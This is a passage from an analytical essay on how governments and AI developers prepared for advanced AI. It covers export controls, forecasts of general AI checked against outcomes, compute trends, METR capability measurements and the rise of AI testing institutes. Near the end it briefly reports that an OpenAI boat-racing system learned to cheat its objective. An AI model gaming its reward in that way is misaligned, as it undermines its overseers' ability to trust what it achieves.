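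The gaps in the controls also count against the idea that AGI was their main purpose. Chinese companies could still legally rent the restricted chips from American cloud providers and train models on them. McGuire acknowledged this and said one could argue that it was better for Chinese developers to use computers the United States could switch off. A government chiefly worried that China would build AGI first would probably have closed this gap at the start. A government worried about losing control of AGI would also have looked at American laboratories, which the controls did not restrict.

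The official explanation changed a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote specifically about "advanced AI models, trained on advanced computing" chips and how China might use them to surpass the American military. The bureau had not used those words in its 2022 explanation, although the limit on fast connections was already aimed at such models. It probably added them because readers knew what a large AI model was by October 2023.

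### What the laboratories had not released

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and disclosed this the following March. It began recruiting outside experts that same August to look for dangers in the model, which was far better than GPT-3 at reasoning, exams and programming. In September, OpenAI sent European officials its paper about GPT-3. Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude that summer and chose not to release it. DeepMind published more of its work, but the public could not use Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September.

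It is unclear whether any of the three companies privately briefed officials on these models in 2022. The best-documented contacts that year, between OpenAI and the Commission, concerned GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, both of which customers were already using. The lack of a published record is weak evidence that no briefings took place, since officials could have seen a demonstration without anyone writing it down, and Buchanan and Clark had known each other's work for years. But no law in the United States, Britain or the EU required a developer to tell the government about a model like GPT-4, so officials would have known about one only if a company chose to tell them.

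### What officials knew on 30 November 2022

Officials could have learned a great deal about AI from published research. The scaling laws had been public for almost three years. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes and solve many school mathematics problems. Buchanan's group understood where this might lead and had acted on it, but only against China. Another White House office, OSTP, had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights three days before the chip controls. The blueprint dealt with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions, and had no legal force.

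Neither the governments negotiating in Brussels nor the British government, despite its 2021 strategy, yet had a team whose job was to test the most capable models.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that day as a free "research preview". It ran on an improved version of GPT-3 that the company had finished training early in the year. Most officials were therefore seeing for the first time technology that was already several months old, while OpenAI's staff were testing GPT-4.

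## Which early judgments held up, and what the meetings changed

Most of what officials and developers said about timing between 2016 and 2021 is still undecided in December 2026, because they forecast that general AI would not arrive before some later date, such as late 2036. Such a forecast can be proved wrong at any time before that date but can't be confirmed until then. Other judgments had earlier deadlines or concerned something measurable. In June 2018, for example, Brockman told Congress that the computing power used in the largest training runs would keep doubling every 3.5 months for at least five years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power used to train the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020.

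| When | Who | Judgment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White House (OSTP) | Machines are very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within 20 years | Undecided until late 2036 |
| October 2016 | White House (OSTP) | Secrecy at commercial laboratories would make progress harder to monitor | Right. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute |
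| November 2016 | Brockman, to the Senate | General AI will take 10 to 100 years | Undecided. The range opened on 30 November 2026 |
| January 2017 | JASON | Deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly" | Wrong. Large language models, the most general systems so far, are deep neural networks |
| August 2017 | Foresight Institute meeting | AGI within 5 to 10 years is a serious possibility | Undecided until August 2027 |
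| February 2018 | Amir Khosrowshahi, Intel | A machine will need 20 years or more to pass the Turing test | Wrong. Chatbots passed for people in controlled conversations by 2025 |
| June 2018 | Tim Persons, GAO | General AI is unlikely for decades, if at all | Undecided until at least 2038 |
| June 2018 | Brockman, to the House | Nobody can confidently rule out AGI within about five years | AGI did not arrive, but he gave no probability, so this does not prove him wrong |
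| June 2018 | Brockman, to the House | Training compute will double every 3.5 months for at least five more years | Wrong about the pace. Growth continued at a slower rate |
| August 2021 | Whittlestone and Clark | AI will keep surprising governments that do not monitor it | Right about ChatGPT |

JASON's mistake probably did the Pentagon less harm than it could have. The panel advised against spending much on AGI, but it also told officials to follow and fund deep learning. A department that took this advice would have backed the right technology, though with less warning of how it would develop.

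### How fast training compute grew

Brockman's error was large because doublings compound. AlphaGo Zero, the last system in OpenAI's 2018 study, took about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train. At Brockman's rate, the largest run would have doubled about seventeen more times by June 2023, reaching about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>, or 145,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came out that March, took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a fortieth of what Brockman had expected by June 2023. Developers now disclose so little that there may have been larger runs.

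AlphaGo Zero was a poor endpoint for the trend line because it used most of its compute to generate its own training data by playing against itself. Epoch AI excludes it as an outlier. Without it, compute for the ten largest models of the day grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, compared with the almost 11-fold growth implied by doubling every 3.5 months. Epoch AI estimates that the slowdown began between October 2016 and August 2019, so growth may already have slowed when Brockman testified.

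Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available. Researchers could scale them up quickly by using more existing chips, until the experiments passed about 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and needed large, purpose-built clusters. If this is right, OpenAI had extrapolated from a one-time period of catching up.

Brockman was right about what mattered more. Compute grew far faster than Moore's law for much longer than five years, and systems became more general as it grew, though he had very little evidence in 2018 that they would. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of language models' improvement over the decade to 2024 to their larger scale.

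Growth in compute may slow again soon. Developers have been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth the money, a limit developers would reach around 2027. They could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

### What models could do by late 2026

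METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its staff time skilled people on each task, then find the task length at which the model fails half the time. In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on tasks with answers a computer could check, and some of their abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

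The models did worse on work that called for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked them to design new AI tests and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program either runs or crashes but hard when nobody will know for a year whether a research idea was good.

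These failures show that the models METR tested did not meet the White House's 2016 definition of general AI, which required a machine to match people at every kind of cognitive task. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, is harder to apply, but Brockman seems to have counted physical jobs such as cleaning up disaster sites. A model that can write software but cannot clear rubble would probably not meet it. Under the looser description Brockman gave the Senate in 2016, general AI already existed.

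### Two forecasts more than twenty years apart

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the remaining gap to close very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

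Their main evidence came from inside Anthropic. METR had estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This is an early, weak form of the feedback that Bostrom described in 2014, in which AI helps to build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. If it continues, 2027 is a reasonable estimate.

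Outsiders can't check much of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The other forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from that spring. The institute defined AGI as an AI system on the market that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median expert's date was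 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047.

The definitions explain little of the gap. Lifland and colleagues require a machine to match top experts at virtually everything, a harder standard than the panel's, yet they expect this decades earlier. The panel also had to allow for the system's cost and the time its members would take to agree, but those are unlikely to add twenty years.

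The panel also answered before METR had examined Anthropic, and some of its short-term forecasts already looked too slow. It expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed. Lifland and colleagues had also underestimated progress. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now inferred. Such surprises are a good reason to move a forecast earlier but a weaker reason to accept 2027, particularly from forecasters who have just found their own model badly wrong and have not established why.

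Tests may also exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real research is this much messier than a test, automating it could take considerably longer than Lifland and colleagues expect.

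How accurate the officials of 2016 and 2018 were depends on which forecast is right. If AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything before 2028, the White House and Persons will have been wrong by about a decade. The panel's figures put the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%. If that is right, "very unlikely" before late 2036 was only slightly overconfident. The panel's median date is also no earlier than the one Owen Cotton-Barratt gave British MPs in 2016, when he said that the average expert expected an even chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2050. The two groups answered different questions, but it is still odd that ten years of large language models changed the median so little.

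### From requests for measurement to testing institutes

Brockman and Jack Clark spent years asking Congress to measure AI, and governments eventually set up bodies to test the most capable models. In April 2023, the British government announced a £100 million taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the standards agency NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

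The timing suggests that ChatGPT mattered more than the requests. Britain promised in September 2021 to monitor AI more precisely, but it didn't announce a team to test the leading models until nineteen months later, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. The requests may have influenced the design, since Clark and the National Security Commission had both wanted NIST to do this sort of work. But NIST was the obvious agency for it and would have been a candidate anyway.

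The institutes also went further than Whittlestone and Clark had proposed in 2021. Whittlestone and Clark had advised governments not to seek information that an ordinary customer couldn't see, which would have ruled out most testing before release. British and American officials now test some models before release, if the companies agree.

OpenAI's 2018 study, which counted the calculations used to train AI models, may have had a more specific influence on regulation. Brockman showed Congress a chart of these counts, and later rules used the same measure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses a systemic risk and puts extra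 duties on its maker. By 2023 officials could also have taken the measure from the scaling laws or Epoch AI's database, so OpenAI deserves only part of the credit.

### Where the participants went

Many of the same people were still involved after ChatGPT, though they had often moved into or out of government. Will Hurd, who had asked in April 2018 whether more general AI was nine months or twenty years away, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and left in 2023 to run for president. Ben Buchanan, who had testified before Hurd's subcommittee, became the White House's special adviser on AI. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked with Buchanan on the chip controls, later joined Anthropic to run its national security policy.

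Jason Matheny, the member of the National Security Commission with the closest ties to research on long-term risk, worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022 and then became head of RAND. The Commerce Department appointed Clark to a national advisory committee on AI in April 2022, when he was already at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who with Dario Amodei and others had written the 2016 paper about the cleaning robot, led safety work at the American institute from 2024.

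These moves are the clearest lasting change that followed the early meetings, although the meetings may not have caused them. Very few people before 2022 understood both government and large neural networks, so any government or laboratory that suddenly needed such people would have hired from the same small group. The moves gave officials expertise they had lacked, and also meant that some officials were dealing with former colleagues or with companies they might later join.

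### What officials asked in 2023

On 4 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. Amodei, who had been a workshop speaker in 2016, attended as Anthropic's chief executive. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also attended, and President Biden dropped by. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how companies could be more open with policymakers and the public, how to test the safety of AI systems, and how to protect those systems from attackers.

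In June 2018, seven members of the House asked about jobs, education and skills, more than about anything else. In the White House's list of risks from May 2023, jobs came after safety, security, civil rights and privacy. By then, officials had also stopped asking the companies to explain AI and started telling them their responsibilities to the public, which included making sure products were safe before release. Neither AGI nor any question about timelines appears in the readout, but the meeting was private, so someone may well have asked.

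Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, did ask about AGI in public that July, at a hearing of a House Armed Services subcommittee. He said that Elon Musk had told the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, that AGI was five to six years away, which surprised him, and he asked the witnesses what they thought. Fox News reported their answers in *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI*. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, called the subject a "distraction" from learning to use existing AI. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute described the estimate as "aspirational". Haniyeh Mahmoudian of the software company DataRobot said it was "obviously not five years", but added that models were heading that way because they could do some tasks nobody had trained them for.

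Hurd had asked an open-ended question in 2018, while Khanna asked about a specific estimate that Musk had given a senior member of Congress in private. But the answers were no better than in 2018. None of the three witnesses worked for a lab trying to build AGI, and Fox News reports no evidence from any of them against Musk's date. Five years from that hearing is July 2028, so "obviously" was too strong. In 2025 Wang became Meta's AI chief, leading Meta Superintelligence Labs.

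### Did the early contact matter?

People who think the early contact prepared governments can point to work that was already under way or in place when ChatGPT arrived. At the May 2023 meeting, the White House referred the companies to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and a plan for a national research computing resource, all begun before ChatGPT. The chip controls were already in force, and Buchanan's group had designed them partly because of the scaling laws. In Brussels, national governments had spent a year arguing about general-purpose systems, so when the public became interested, negotiators could revise a category already in the draft AI Act instead of inventing one.

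Little of the preparation was for general AI, which weakens this case. The Blueprint dealt with discrimination and privacy, and NIST's framework is voluntary advice for any organisation that uses AI. The European governments had put off deciding their rules for general-purpose systems. The chip controls are the best example, because officials who expected rapid progress acted on that expectation in a way they could not have improvised in a few weeks. But even those officials say that published research persuaded them, and they don't credit any hearing or company briefing.

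The argument that the contact changed little is based on how often people had to repeat the same requests. In 2016 the White House recommended that companies keep the government informed of their progress. Seven years later, Harris was still telling companies to be more open with policymakers. By September 2026 the government could examine some models for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agreed, and the White House did not plan to publish the rules (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to pass a "basic framework" after he first testified in 2023, but that it had not.

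Congress is arguably the wrong place to look for change. Officials reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release in 2026, whereas in August 2022 no government had a team that could have tested GPT-4. A voluntary review is much better than none, but it is weakest in the most important case, when a developer has a dangerous model and a reason to keep it from officials. The Astra review also shows more about what governments did after ChatGPT than about the earlier meetings.

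A less charitable view is that the meetings mainly served developers. Altman held back his letter calling for regulation while he set up a laboratory. OpenAI then asked two committees of Congress for measurement and research money, and in 2022 it asked European officials to narrow their rules. Measuring AI placed almost no burden on developers and let them keep making every decision about training and release. Altman's reported pitch to intelligence officials, if it happened, was a request for billions of dollars. Axios notes a related criticism that the regulation OpenAI and Anthropic do support could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

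But OpenAI told Congress things that a company seeking only favours, or only to be left alone, would not have said. It said that AGI might be five years away, that its own boat-racing system had learned to cheat, and that decisions about AI should not rest solely with "people like me". The reported request for billions failed, and the laboratories lost the argument in Europe, which now has specific rules for general-purpose models. The developers' interests are clearer in what they left out. Brockman never suggested that companies report their training runs, and Clark advised governments not to ask for confidential information about unreleased models. Officials had few independent experts who could have advised them to ask for this information.
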